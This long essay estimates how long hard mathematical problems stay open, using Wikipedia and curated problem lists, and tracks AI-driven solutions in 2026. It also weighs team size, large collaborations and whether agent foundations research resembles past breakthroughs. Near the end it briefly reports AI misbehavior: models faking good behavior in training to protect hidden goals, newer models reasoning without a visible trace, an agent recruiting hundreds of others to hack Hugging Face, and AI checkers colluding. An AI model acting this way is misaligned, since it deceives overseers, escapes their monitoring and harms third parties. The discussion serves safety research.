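The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2 percent a year, so recent ones made up much of the list. A conjecture from 1990 could count as solved in 2012 only if it had taken 22 years or less, which makes typical solution times look too short. To correct for this, Hisano and Sornette simulated growing lists of conjectures and looked for a solution rate that would produce something like the real data. A constant rate of 1 percent fit about as well as three more complicated patterns, and they chose it because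 it was the simplest. They concluded that there was too little data, and that mathematics had changed too much, for a firm answer.

Hisano and Sornette nevertheless gave P versus NP a 41 percent chance of being solved by 2024. They did not show the calculation, but a rate of 1 percent a year gives this figure for the 53 years from Cook's paper in 1971 to 2024. Most of those years had already passed when they wrote. Given that the problem was still open in 2012, the same rate gives only about an 11 percent chance of a solution by 2024.

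The two half-lives, 69 and 117 years, are at least similar. But both studies used Wikipedia, so they probably have the same biases.

### Which problems people remember

People often remember a conjecture because it lasted. If someone poses a question at a conference and a colleague answers it a week later, the question probably won't get a Wikipedia page.

Suppose mathematicians pose 100 conjectures, of which 80 are easy and have a half-life of 5 years, and 20 are hard and have a half-life of 100 years. After 20 years, about 5 of the easy ones and 17 of the hard ones are still open. If only these 22 become famous, half of them stay open for more than 80 years after they are posed, even though mathematicians solve half of the original 100 within seven years.

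A researcher could reduce this bias by measuring how long each conjecture stayed open after it became famous. Bergal counts from when each conjecture was posed, which includes early years when a quick solution would have kept it off the list. Hisano and Sornette found signs of the same problem in their data, which seemed to be missing many conjectures that had lasted between a few years and a few decades.

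Other biases work in the opposite direction. Bergal suggests that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. A conjecture that mathematicians failed to settle in 1800 and then forgot is missing from the data, which makes the half-life look too short.

Lists of conjectures also leave out questions that people dropped or replaced. Sometimes it isn't clear whether a question has an answer. Hilbert's first problem asked whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that such a set exists. Mathematicians disagree about whether that counts as a solution. Hilbert's request for axioms for probability would not be on a list of conjectures, because it was not a statement that could be true or false.

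### Lists made in advance

If a list of open problems is made before anyone knows which will be solved, later success can't affect which problems are on it. The 23 problems in Hilbert's *Mathematical Problems* are the oldest well-known list of this kind. In August 2026 the AI evaluation group METR published a count of what had happened to those problems and to the ones on several newer lists.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* divides Hilbert's problems into 28 parts and lists 12 as resolved, seven as open, and nine as vague or having partial or disputed solutions. The most recent of the 12 was resolved in 1998, when Thomas Hales proved that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than the way grocers stack oranges.

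Without those nine parts, 7 of the remaining 19 were still open after 126 years, which implies a half-life of about 87 years. Counting the nine as open gives 16 of 28 and a half-life of about 156 years. The classification is also uncertain, since MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, lists the sixteenth problem both as unresolved and as too vague ever to be solved.

The table uses METR's counts and assumes a constant solution rate for each list. The counts run to August 2026, except for those for Ben Green's list, which stop at the end of 2025.

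| List | Problems | Resolved | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900), without the nine unclear parts | 19 | 12 | 87 years |
| Stephen Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5 | 60 years |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | 117 years |
| Ben Green's problems (2018) | 101 | 13 | 35 years |

The estimate from the prize problems depends on a single solution, so its match with Bergal's 117 years is a coincidence. Green's list is more useful for judging ordinary research because it is much larger and most of its problems are less famous, having been collected for specialists in number theory and related fields. Mathematicians solved problems on the list about three times as fast as Bergal's estimate would suggest. This is some evidence that fame makes the Wikipedia half-lives too long, although Green's revisions to his list weaken the comparison.

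#### Hilbert's forecast

According to a well-known story, Hilbert compared three problems in a lecture around 1920. He said he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the youngest people in the audience might see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But he said nobody in the room would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental (not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients).

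Mathematicians solved the three problems in the opposite order. Platonic Realms' *Hilbert's Problems* records that Gelfond in 1934 and Schneider in 1935 independently solved Hilbert's seventh problem, which covers 2^√2. Hilbert was still alive. Proofs followed for Fermat's theorem in 1995 and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

The dates of the solutions are well documented, but Hilbert's forecast is not. The usual source is Constance Reid's biography of him, which relies on the memory of Carl Ludwig Siegel, who heard the lecture as a student. People also repeat the story because Hilbert was very wrong, so it shows that a great mathematician could misjudge which problems were hardest, but not how often experts do.

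### What 13 years without an answer shows

Suppose a question posed in 2013, when MIRI turned to agent foundations, has a half-life of 117 years. Thirteen years is one ninth of that half-life, so the chance that the question is still open in 2026 is 2^(−1/9), or about 93 percent.

If the half-life is 15 years instead, the chance that the question would still be open after 13 years is 2^(−13/15), or about 55 percent. With a 117-year half-life, the chance is 93 percent, so 13 years without an answer favor the longer half-life by about 1.7 to 1. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 2013 should now give the longer one a 63 percent chance. If the alternative is a half-life of 5 years, the chance of lasting this long is 16 percent. The ratio is then about 5.6 to 1, and the longer half-life should get an 85 percent chance.

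Several unanswered questions would be stronger evidence than one. If the six topics on the 2014 agenda were independent problems, the chance of all six staying open for 13 years would be 63 percent with a half-life of 117 years and 3 percent with a half-life of 15 years, a ratio of about 23 to 1. But the topics are not independent, because one missing idea could hold up several of them. Logical induction has also partly answered one.

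These ratios also don't show whether the research program is any good. They compare slow problems with fast ones, and a misdirected program would produce no answers either.

#### Forecasting the next 13 years

If the solution rate is constant, a problem's age doesn't affect its chance of being solved in a given number of further years. A problem with a half-life of 117 years has a 7 percent chance of being solved in its first 13 years, and if it is still open after that, it has the same chance in the next 13.

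Another approach uses only the problem's age. Suppose a problem has been open for T years, and an observer has no reason to think this is early or late in the total time it will stay open. The fraction of that time already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The problem will stay open for at least another t years only if that fraction is at most T/(T + t), so the chance of a solution within t years is t/(T + t). The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularized this kind of reasoning in 1993. For a problem that has been open for 13 years, it gives a 50 percent chance of a solution in the next 13.

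| Assumption | Chance of a solution in the next 13 years |
|---|---|
| Half-life of 117 years (Bergal) | 7% |
| Half-life of 69 years (Hisano and Sornette) | 12% |
| Half-life of 35 years (Green's list) | 23% |
| Half-life of 15 years | 45% |
| The t/(T + t) rule | 50% |
| Half-life of 5 years | 84% |

All of these forecasts are for the same question with the same history, so the assumption matters far more than the 13 years do.

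The 50 percent figure is probably too optimistic for a problem like the ones on Wikipedia. An observer who starts by treating every solution rate as equally likely gets the same formula, but that assumption gives high rates most of the weight. Even after 13 years without an answer, this observer gives only a 12 percent chance to rates of 1 percent a year or less, the range that contains both Wikipedia estimates. The weakness of the constant-rate forecasts is that they assume people will keep solving problems at the same pace.

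In 2025, when the Riemann hypothesis was 166 years old, the age rule and Bergal's half-life both happened to give it about a 0.6 percent chance of being solved within a year.

### The solution rate in 2026

By August 2026, AI had still helped solve few of the problems on lists made in advance. METR counted three such results that year. One was the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on Smale's list. The other two settled one of Green's problems and half of another. METR called this "some evidence of acceleration, but it is weak".

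The numbers for Green's list support that judgment. Mathematicians solved just under two of his problems a year from 2019 to 2025. METR knew of three that people or AI had at least partly settled since the end of 2025. Even at the old rate, the chance of three or more in eight months was about one in eight.

METR saw a clearer increase on Thomas Bloom's much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, but it could not find a reliable baseline. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of these problems changed from "open" to "solved" on Bloom's website in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. METR instead dated each solution by the year of the paper cited for it, although Bloom warns against this. Its figures show an increase starting in 2024, which METR could not explain.

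#### OpenAI's October release

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers written by an internal model. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the papers fall into 372 groups of related results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 73 papers in 40 groups for theoretical computer science.

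The 372 results are therefore about 9 percent of the problems the model tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of them as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems tried. Mathematicians would need about ten years to solve 6 percent of a list at Bergal's rate, or about three years at the rate for Green's list. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, though this excludes the time people spent choosing the problems.

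OpenAI soon had to correct some of the papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error broke the argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Another 14 proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These corrections are too few to change the overall picture. Complete machine-checked proofs in Lean accompanied 42 percent of the results.

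The release is useful because it includes a figure for failures, which most announcements of AI results do not. But the 9 percent success rate is for problems that OpenAI chose, and a different set could give a much higher or lower rate. The next model may also be able to solve problems that this one failed to solve in October.

Leech and colleagues also report that the release included apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems. That ranking comes from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), where language models judge which of two problems is more important. ProofAtlas does not present the ranking as an expert consensus.

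#### The most-discussed problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

If all 100 were open at the start of those six months, the implied half-life is about 11 months. For the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, the same calculation gives a half-life of more than 61 years, which is consistent with the older estimates. The difference is too large for the biases in those estimates to explain.

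Also, only a minority of AI's successes were counterexamples, which can be easier to find and check than general proofs. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's release, the share was 21 percent.

METR's August assessment is now out of date, even for the lists it used. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs raised the number of solved Millennium Prize Problems from one to three out of seven, which reduced the implied half-life from 117 years to 32. That figure is still an average over 26 years, and AI could not help during most of them.

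The 11-month half-life is not a reliable basis for long-range forecasts. AI may have solved the easier problems first, in which case the rate will fall, or better models may raise it further. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that "say 99%" of current questions would be solved by the end of 2026. The count of 32 in 100 is remarkable but far below his prediction.

These counts also cover only problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely, so nobody yet knows how much AI has raised the solution rate for questions that require a new definition.

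## How many people it takes

These solution rates don't account for how many people worked on the problems. In each of the four solved cases, one or two people took the decisive step. Many more had worked on the problem or built tools for it, but nobody has counted them, so every figure in the third column is an order-of-magnitude guess.

| Case | Who took the decisive step | Others who worked on it or its tools (guess) | What the others supplied |
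|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Wiles, with Taylor for the repair | Hundreds | The theory of elliptic curves and modular forms |
| Foundations of probability | Kolmogorov | Dozens | Measure theory and earlier attempts at axioms |
| Computability | Church and Turing, separately | Dozens | An exact logical language and Gödel's coding |
| P versus NP | Nobody yet | Hundreds, perhaps thousands | The modern question and the three barriers |
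| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude | Hundreds, perhaps thousands | Most of modern number theory |

The guess at the number of people is most reliable for probability. About ten people had proposed axioms or a rival theory before Kolmogorov, and several others had built the measure theory he used. About 150 researchers answered Gasarch's 2012 poll on P versus NP, and the field is larger than that. The guess for Fermat's theorem excludes the people who sent in incorrect proofs for the 1908 prize.

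The numbers in the second column are small partly because people give most of the credit to whoever finishes. Someone who considered Ribet's theorem the decisive step for Fermat would also have to count Frey and Serre, whose ideas led to it. More people may also have been able to take a decisive step than took it. Post, for example, was close to the definition of computability when Church and Turing published.

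### Studies of team size

In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi published a study of 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, counting any two or more authors as a team. Over 45 years, the average number of authors per paper in science and engineering rose from 1.9 to 3.5. In mathematics, the share of papers by teams rose from 19 to 57 percent, despite the subject's reputation for solitary work. The average number of authors per mathematics paper rose from 1.22 to 1.84, so a typical team was still a pair.

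Papers by teams also attracted more citations. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Excluding self-citations made little difference. In mathematics, the advantage shrank over the period, but team papers still received 67 percent more citations on average.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) tried to measure whether a paper opened a new direction or extended an old one, which citation counts don't show. Their paper, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which Nature published in revised form in 2019, uses a disruption index based on how later papers cite a piece of work. Suppose six later papers cite a study but none of its references, two cite both the study and its references, and two cite only the references. The index subtracts the second number from the first and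 divides by the total, which gives (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score near 1 means later researchers cite the study in place of the work it drew on, and a score near −1 means they cite both together.

Wu and his coauthors measured disruption for about 42 million papers, along with patents and software projects. As teams grew from one member to 50, the disruption of their papers fell by 70 percent. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5 percent most cited, but 72 percent more likely to write one among the 5 percent most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist on teams of different sizes and adjusted for subject.

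The main criticism is that the index depends on the length of the reference list. Suppose the paper in the example above had listed more references for the same work. Two of the six papers might also cite one of the extra references, and ten other papers might cite the extra references but not the paper itself. The score would then be (4 − 4)/20, or zero. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found that larger teams cite more references. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from the larger teams' papers until the lists were as long as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size.

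Huang and Xie also proposed an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. This index was better at picking out work that had won Nobel Prizes and other honors, and it also rose with team size.

In a reply the same month, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) argue that the new index classifies almost any important paper as disruptive. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 400, at most 400 later papers can cite both, so at least 600 cite the paper but not the reference. The score for that reference must be positive, and most reference lists contain many such little-cited works. Of the 107 Nobel-winning papers that the original index rated as developing earlier work, the new one rated 106 as disruptive.

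Lin and colleagues also found that among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were still more likely than single authors to write the 5 percent that most strongly developed earlier work. This supports only half of the original claim, because it doesn't show that small teams write more of the most disruptive papers when the lists are equally long.

The dispute is unresolved and has limited relevance to agent foundations. Both indexes measure how people cite a paper, not how hard the problem was. The difference Lin and colleagues found was also largest for teams of ten or more, which are unusual in mathematics.

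### Two large collaborations

The classification of finite simple groups is the best example of a deep problem that took many people to solve. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the basic pieces of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. Otto Hölder asked for a complete list of them in 1892. The list has three infinite families and 26 exceptions.

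According to Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* (2026), more than 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in some 500 articles, which fill between 10,000 and 15,000 journal pages. They wrote almost all of it between 1950 and the early 1980s. Gorenstein, who coordinated the final stage, estimated that several hundred people were involved.

Work on classifying the finite simple groups was haphazard for the first two decades, with duplication and false starts. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein presented a plan that divided the problem into cases. He explained which cases existing papers covered, which were still open and where he expected difficulties. Colleagues considered the plan good but completely unrealistic. Yet it let a newcomer pick one case and work on it, and by 1976 some of the leading researchers thought the classification was nearly finished. Mathematicians agreed around 1980 that it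 was complete, although Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not finish a missing case until 2004.

Remmert and Waldecker think the classification could have happened without Gorenstein, but perhaps decades later. They also stress the conferences and year-long programs that brought people together. The US Air Force paid $133,500 for one at Princeton in 1968–69, or about $1.3 million in 2025 dollars.

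Researchers kept discovering new simple groups during this work, so for most of the period nobody could state the final theorem exactly. That is mildly encouraging for agent foundations, because it shows that many people can work together before they know what the answer will look like. But the researchers agreed on what a finite simple group was, so they could tell when someone had settled a case.

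Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* records that in 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked whether large groups could also solve problems that don't split naturally into parts. Gowers tested this with the first Polymath project, in which anyone could contribute ideas on a blog to help find an elementary proof of a known theorem about games like tic-tac-toe. According to the theorem, if a board has enough dimensions, any choice of a fixed share of its squares contains a complete line.

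Participants in the Polymath project had a convincing outline of a proof within about six weeks, though writing it up took closer to six months. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted 23 people who made notable contributions. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) reported more than two dozen contributors and 800 substantive comments. Gowers had expected dozens of people, but said the number settled at "a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

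The eighth project began with a breakthrough by one person, Yitang Zhang, who proved in May 2013 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes at most 70 million apart. The twin prime conjecture is that this is true even for pairs 2 apart. The participants' retrospective, *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), describes how they split Zhang's argument into five parts, and a group working on one part passed each improvement to the next group. After about three months they had reduced the bound from 70 million to 4,680. The project had "perhaps a dozen or two active participants".

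That October James Maynard, who had stayed out of the project to avoid competing with it, announced a simpler method that reduced the gap to 600. Terence Tao, the project's host, had begun to reach similar conclusions independently. Maynard then joined the project, and about eight months later the group had reduced the gap to 246. In this case individuals found the two main new ideas, and the group was very good at improving on them.

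Polymath has a mixed record on other problems. An online group using the same format quickly agreed that a claimed proof of P ≠ NP had errors that its author was unlikely to fix. But several projects stalled after promising starts. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* suggests that famous conjectures may suit the format less well, because experts already know all the dead ends. Maynard thought the prime gaps project went smoothly partly because its goals were clear and its parts were easy to separate. The participants could also track their progress with a single number, which agent foundations doesn't have.

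### Whether alignment researchers stack

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team of skilled researchers four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a newcomer with the drive to lead research starts a new line of work rather than speeding up an existing one. For example, he thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Paul Christiano's research programs gained nothing from each other, and that John Wentworth's arrival had not really sped up either one.

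Soares thought that collaborators and practical support might make one of these leaders about twice as fast. He had also tried several ways to get people who could lead research to pursue the same direction, and had failed. He thought this was because there are very many possible directions, few people have an intuition that can guide them along one, and two such people rarely share the same intuition. He considered this normal for a new field, but worrying if time is short.

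He illustrated the worry with what he called a crappy toy model. In it, every line of work succeeds after exactly 30 years, so adding more lines does not make the first success come sooner. He acknowledged that real lines of work take different amounts of time, so new people help at least a little.

One reply was that separate lines of research help a lot if success is unpredictable. Suppose each line has the same chance of success every year, with an average wait of 30 years. With ten independent lines, the average wait for the first success is only three years, the same as if the work on all ten had added up perfectly. But if each line needs 20 years of preparation, followed by an unpredictable wait that averages ten, one line takes 30 years on average and ten lines take 21. Soares's argument therefore depends mainly on how much of the work has to happen in sequence, which nobody has measured.

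Others replied that most lines of research probably lead nowhere, and that researchers can only find out which by trying them. If each line has a 5 percent chance of ever succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten independent lines succeeds is about 40 percent. The chance would be lower if the researchers shared a mistaken assumption, because their lines would tend to fail together.

A larger community can also help people who don't join its projects. Later researchers can read about failed approaches instead of repeating them, and can use tools that others built. Zhang worked alone, but he combined a method by Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım with arguments by four other mathematicians. Wiles worked mostly in private, and he too relied on theory that others had published.

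Some critics thought researchers failed to build on each other's work partly for cultural reasons. One argued that alignment forums reward people for inventing their own frameworks, whereas academic journals require authors to build on earlier work. The history of the classification suggests another explanation, that people build on each other's work once someone has divided the problem into clear parts. In a small example from agent foundations, Yudkowsky and Christiano co-wrote the 2014 paper on FairBot with four others, and that paper concerned a precisely stated problem.

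### The size of agent foundations

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that active agent foundations organizations had the equivalent of eight full-time people, with five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. That is a little over 1 percent of the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety. The figure leaves out many independent researchers and academics, as well as MIRI's team, which the analysis put at ten people before the closure. Iliad's *Announcing* advertised a five-day agent foundations conference for about 35 people in March 2026, which is another indication of the field's size.

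Few researchers work on the same goal by other routes. A 2026 post, *PSA*, lists only a handful of groups that work directly on aligning AI much smarter than people. One reply estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, but that count included people who study and improve current models.

A few dozen people is not a small number for the central question itself, since only about ten had proposed foundations for probability before Kolmogorov. Agent foundations is similar in size to the small groups that took the decisive steps listed in the table. But this is weak evidence that it will succeed, because small groups that failed left much less of a record.

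The larger difference, shown in the third column, is that agent foundations has few people nearby who test its definitions, simplify its proofs or build theory that it might need later. It has borrowed from logic, probability and game theory, which have far more researchers. But Church had Gödel and Kleene to test his definition of computability, and a new definition of an agent gets much less scrutiny.

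The field's 13 years may also represent little work when measured in person-years. Ten people working full time from 2013 to 2026 would have done 130 person-years of work. The classification of finite simple groups took 1,000 if 100 mathematicians each spent ten years on it, which is only an assumption.

### Counting AI agents

AI makes the number of people a much worse measure of effort. Alpöge is the only person in the second column for the Riemann hypothesis, but one mathematician can now direct many copies of a model at once. Leech and colleagues mention earlier swarms of 10,000 agents, although the average result in OpenAI's October release used far too little computing for a swarm of that size.

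Counting each copy as a researcher would be misleading. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may all overlook the same idea. Ten of them are probably worth less than ten independent lines of work. Their contributions can also be as uneven as people's, as in the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis.

On the other hand, adding copies of an AI might help more than adding people, because one researcher can give every copy the same line of thought. Claude's machine-checked proof of Fermat's theorem suggests that the copies also need a shared plan, in that case a tree of linked statements. Gorenstein's plan served a similar purpose for group theorists. Nobody has such a tree for a theory of logical counterfactuals, so a researcher with a thousand agents would first have to work out how to divide the problem.

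## Whether agent foundations belongs with these problems

MIRI's leaders made some of these comparisons themselves. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, described how hard questions can move from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. His main example was causation. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how to learn what causes what, and some thought it was impossible without experiments. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that observations alone are sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that finds causal relations in seconds.

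For example, suppose rain and a sprinkler can each make the grass wet, and the sprinkler runs on a timer, regardless of the weather. Over a whole year, knowing whether it rained doesn't help predict whether the sprinkler ran. But on days when the grass is wet, no rain means the sprinkler probably ran. Under standard assumptions, this pattern rules out the wet grass as a cause of either.

Muehlhauser thought parts of the theory of safe AI were following the same path. One was Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, that players who reason alike should cooperate because each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Muehlhauser thought researchers had mostly turned this idea into mathematics through their work on programs that cooperate.

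In a 2015 account of MIRI's approach, Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, drew an analogy to probability theory. He wrote that people who tried to make uncertainty exact had reasoned themselves into paradoxes for hundreds of years before Kolmogorov succeeded. He thought the question of how an ideal reasoner would handle logical uncertainty was about as general as the one Kolmogorov had answered.

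Soares also used chess to explain why theory should come first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move doesn't. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, and Soares counted another 46 years to Deep Blue. He thought that a programmer who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing is probably missing a concept. By that test, AI researchers were probably missing one, because nobody knew how to program even a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible.

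Chess is the weakest of these examples because its rules were already exact in Poe's time. Causation and probability are closer to agent foundations.

### Questions that stayed in philosophy

All of these examples are successes. Soares wrote that many people who tried to lay foundations for a new field had succeeded, but he didn't count the ones who failed. Nobody seems to have made such a count, which would include some very old questions.

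Plato asked what distinguishes knowledge from a belief that happens to be true. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to a natural answer, that knowledge is a true belief held for a good reason. In a similar case, someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and the person has a good reason for it, yet most philosophers would say that this person doesn't know the time. Philosophers still haven't agreed on how to repair the definition.

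Mathematicians did take over part of the question. In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka published a logic of knowledge, which computer scientists now use to analyze what machines on a network can know about one another. The logic assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know, an assumption that also causes trouble for standard probability theory. It also doesn't explain what turns a true belief into knowledge. Philosophers have made even less progress toward an agreed account of free will, or of what makes someone the same person over time.

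A list of the questions philosophers still discuss is biased in the other direction. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1912 that once people can answer a question definitely, they stop calling it philosophy, so such a list leaves out most of the successes. MIRI's list leaves out the failures, so we can't calculate a success rate from either one.

These histories support a weaker version of Muehlhauser's account, in which mathematicians take over a useful part of a question and leave the rest. Pearl's methods are useful even though philosophers still disagree about what a cause is. A theory of agents might similarly help engineers without settling what a goal is. Whether it would make AI safe depends on what it leaves out, as with Solomonoff's ideal learner.

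### Whether the questions are exact enough

Most questions in agent foundations are too vague for everyone to recognize an answer, unlike the questions that Fermat, Riemann and Cook left behind. Vague questions can become exact, and the field's defenders can point out that "procedure" was a vague term until 1936. But that example doesn't show that the questions in agent foundations will become exact too. Better evidence is that a few questions in the field have become exact recently.

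Some come from the study of programs that read each other's code. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) reversed FairBot to get a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, up to some length, that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it looks more generous than FairBot. The proof uses the same argument from Löb's theorem that shows two FairBots cooperate.

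In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled a problem left open in 2022 about what happens when this program plays against a length-limited FairBot, and they checked the result in Lean. They also studied programs with only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. This is a concern for safety methods that rely on AI systems to check one another, because their cooperation could become collusion.

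Progress on the definition of an agent is harder to judge. Levine compares two definitions. Economists usually treat an agent as something that scores every outcome and chooses the action with the highest average score. Some neuroscientists treat an agent as a predictor whose goal is a set of probabilities for what it would like to observe. If an animal's goal gives 90 percent to feeling warm and 10 percent to feeling cold, then cold counts as surprising, and the animal looks for shelter to avoid the surprise.

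The two definitions partly agree. Taking the logarithm of each probability turns the animal's goal into scores of about −0.1 for warm and −2.3 for cold, and an economist's agent with those scores would also look for shelter. But the predictor values information for its own sake, while the economist's agent values it only if it might help with a later choice. The definitions of computability agreed exactly, so this partial agreement is weaker evidence that researchers have found the right concept.

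#### The example of cryptography

Cryptography may be a better precedent than any of the five cases. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit, has taken it as a model. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. They say people used to build codes, break them and patch them, until researchers defined security exactly.

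In 1982 Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed that a code is secure if an eavesdropper with limited computing time can learn essentially nothing from a coded message that they couldn't have worked out without it. Surprisingly, this means that a secure code that lets anyone encode a message must be partly random. If "yes" always produced the same coded message, an eavesdropper could encode both "yes" and "no" and see which one matched.

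Logical induction has a similar definition, since it bounds what a trader with limited computing time can gain. But cryptographers agreed on what the eavesdropper must not learn, and people agree much less about what a very capable AI system must not do.

### Endless problems and impossible ones

Alignment may not be a single problem like Fermat's Last Theorem. The researcher Kaarel argues in *alignment is infinite* that people will have to keep working out how to become smarter safely for as long as they keep becoming smarter. The argument is that new ways of thinking will bring new dangers, most of which nobody can study in advance. Kaarel finds it hard to imagine a bright person in 1900 foreseeing the internet and working out how to manage it. On this view, no textbook could solve alignment once and for all.

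But Kaarel also describes smaller problems that people can finish, such as ending the current period of danger from AI, and supports a field that works on the rest indefinitely. The topics on MIRI's 2014 agenda are closer to these smaller problems. Mathematics is endless too, but people still proved Fermat's Last Theorem. If Kaarel is right, it makes little sense to ask how long alignment will take, but we can still reasonably ask that about a theory of logical counterfactuals.

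The answer may also be an impossibility proof. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that nobody had published even a rigorous argument that people could control AI with general human-level abilities. Some critics compare the search for a safe version of such AI to the search for a perpetual motion machine. They want funders to pay for attempts to prove that no solution exists.

A proof that nobody can control a certain kind of AI wouldn't take agent foundations out of the comparison, since the decision problem and Hilbert's tenth problem both ended with impossibility proofs. It would also need the field's help, because someone would first have to define "control" and that kind of AI exactly. The proof would be a strong reason not to build that kind of AI, though other kinds might still be controllable. Similarly, no procedure solves the halting problem for every program,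 but programmers can prove that a particular program stops if they write it with that in mind.

### Whether safe AI needs the theory

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo program, P versus NP, and impossible. Agent foundations would matter most near the P versus NP mark, where adding money and engineers doesn't bring much progress.

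Evan Hubinger of Anthropic used the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought alignment could well be as hard as Apollo. He was "somewhat skeptical" that it was as hard as P versus NP, but thought it could be close. He considered most current models fairly well aligned, because people could still review what a model had done and catch bad behavior. Such review will stop working once models do things too complex for people to understand.

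Hubinger worried most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because these tasks reward gathering resources and power. A model that developed its own long-term goals this way might behave well during training only to protect those goals.

Part of Hubinger's reassurance is already out of date. The misbehaving models he described wrote down their reasoning where people could read it, but Levine reported in September 2026 that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. He also described an incident that July in which an AI agent gave hundreds of other agents the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they adopted it.

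In 2026 Roger Dearnaley tried to place alignment on Olah's scale by comparing amounts of work. His estimates are very rough, and language models produced most of them.

| Problem | Estimated person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Apollo, including earlier rocketry | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years, unsolved |
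| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years, unfinished |

People have put far less work into P versus NP than into Apollo, so the upper part of the scale can't be measuring effort. Dearnaley concluded that it measures how much a problem needs a new way of thinking, which money can't easily buy. He judged alignment to be harder than steam engine safety, probably easier than Apollo or P versus NP, and perhaps 10 to 20 percent finished.

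He argued that alignment would resemble P versus NP only if most of today's safety work were useless for AI much smarter than people, and the missing piece were something abstract that few people study, such as agent foundations. He doubted this because people usually make things safe by adding many precautions and fixing failures, as they did with aircraft and nuclear power. He named cryptography as an exception, which is the precedent RESI chose. Much of the disagreement about agent foundations therefore depends on whether making AI safe will be more like making aircraft safe or more like making codes secure.

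Hubinger's own list of research that alignment needs includes looking inside models, supervising systems smarter than their supervisors and predicting how models will behave outside their training, but it doesn't include a theory of agents.

The best reply is that testing can't rule out failures in conditions that nobody thought to test. Soares described an experiment in which the researchers Bird and Layzell used a search program to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The circuit it found worked only because parts of the board acted as a radio receiver and picked up a signal from a nearby computer. Tests in that room would not have revealed the problem. RESI similarly argues that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain.

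This is a good argument for having some theory of what a system will do, but the theory need not start with ideal agents. A theory of how training shapes neural networks might serve just as well. Engineers may also make a lot of progress with informal rules, as insurers did before Kolmogorov axiomatized probability.

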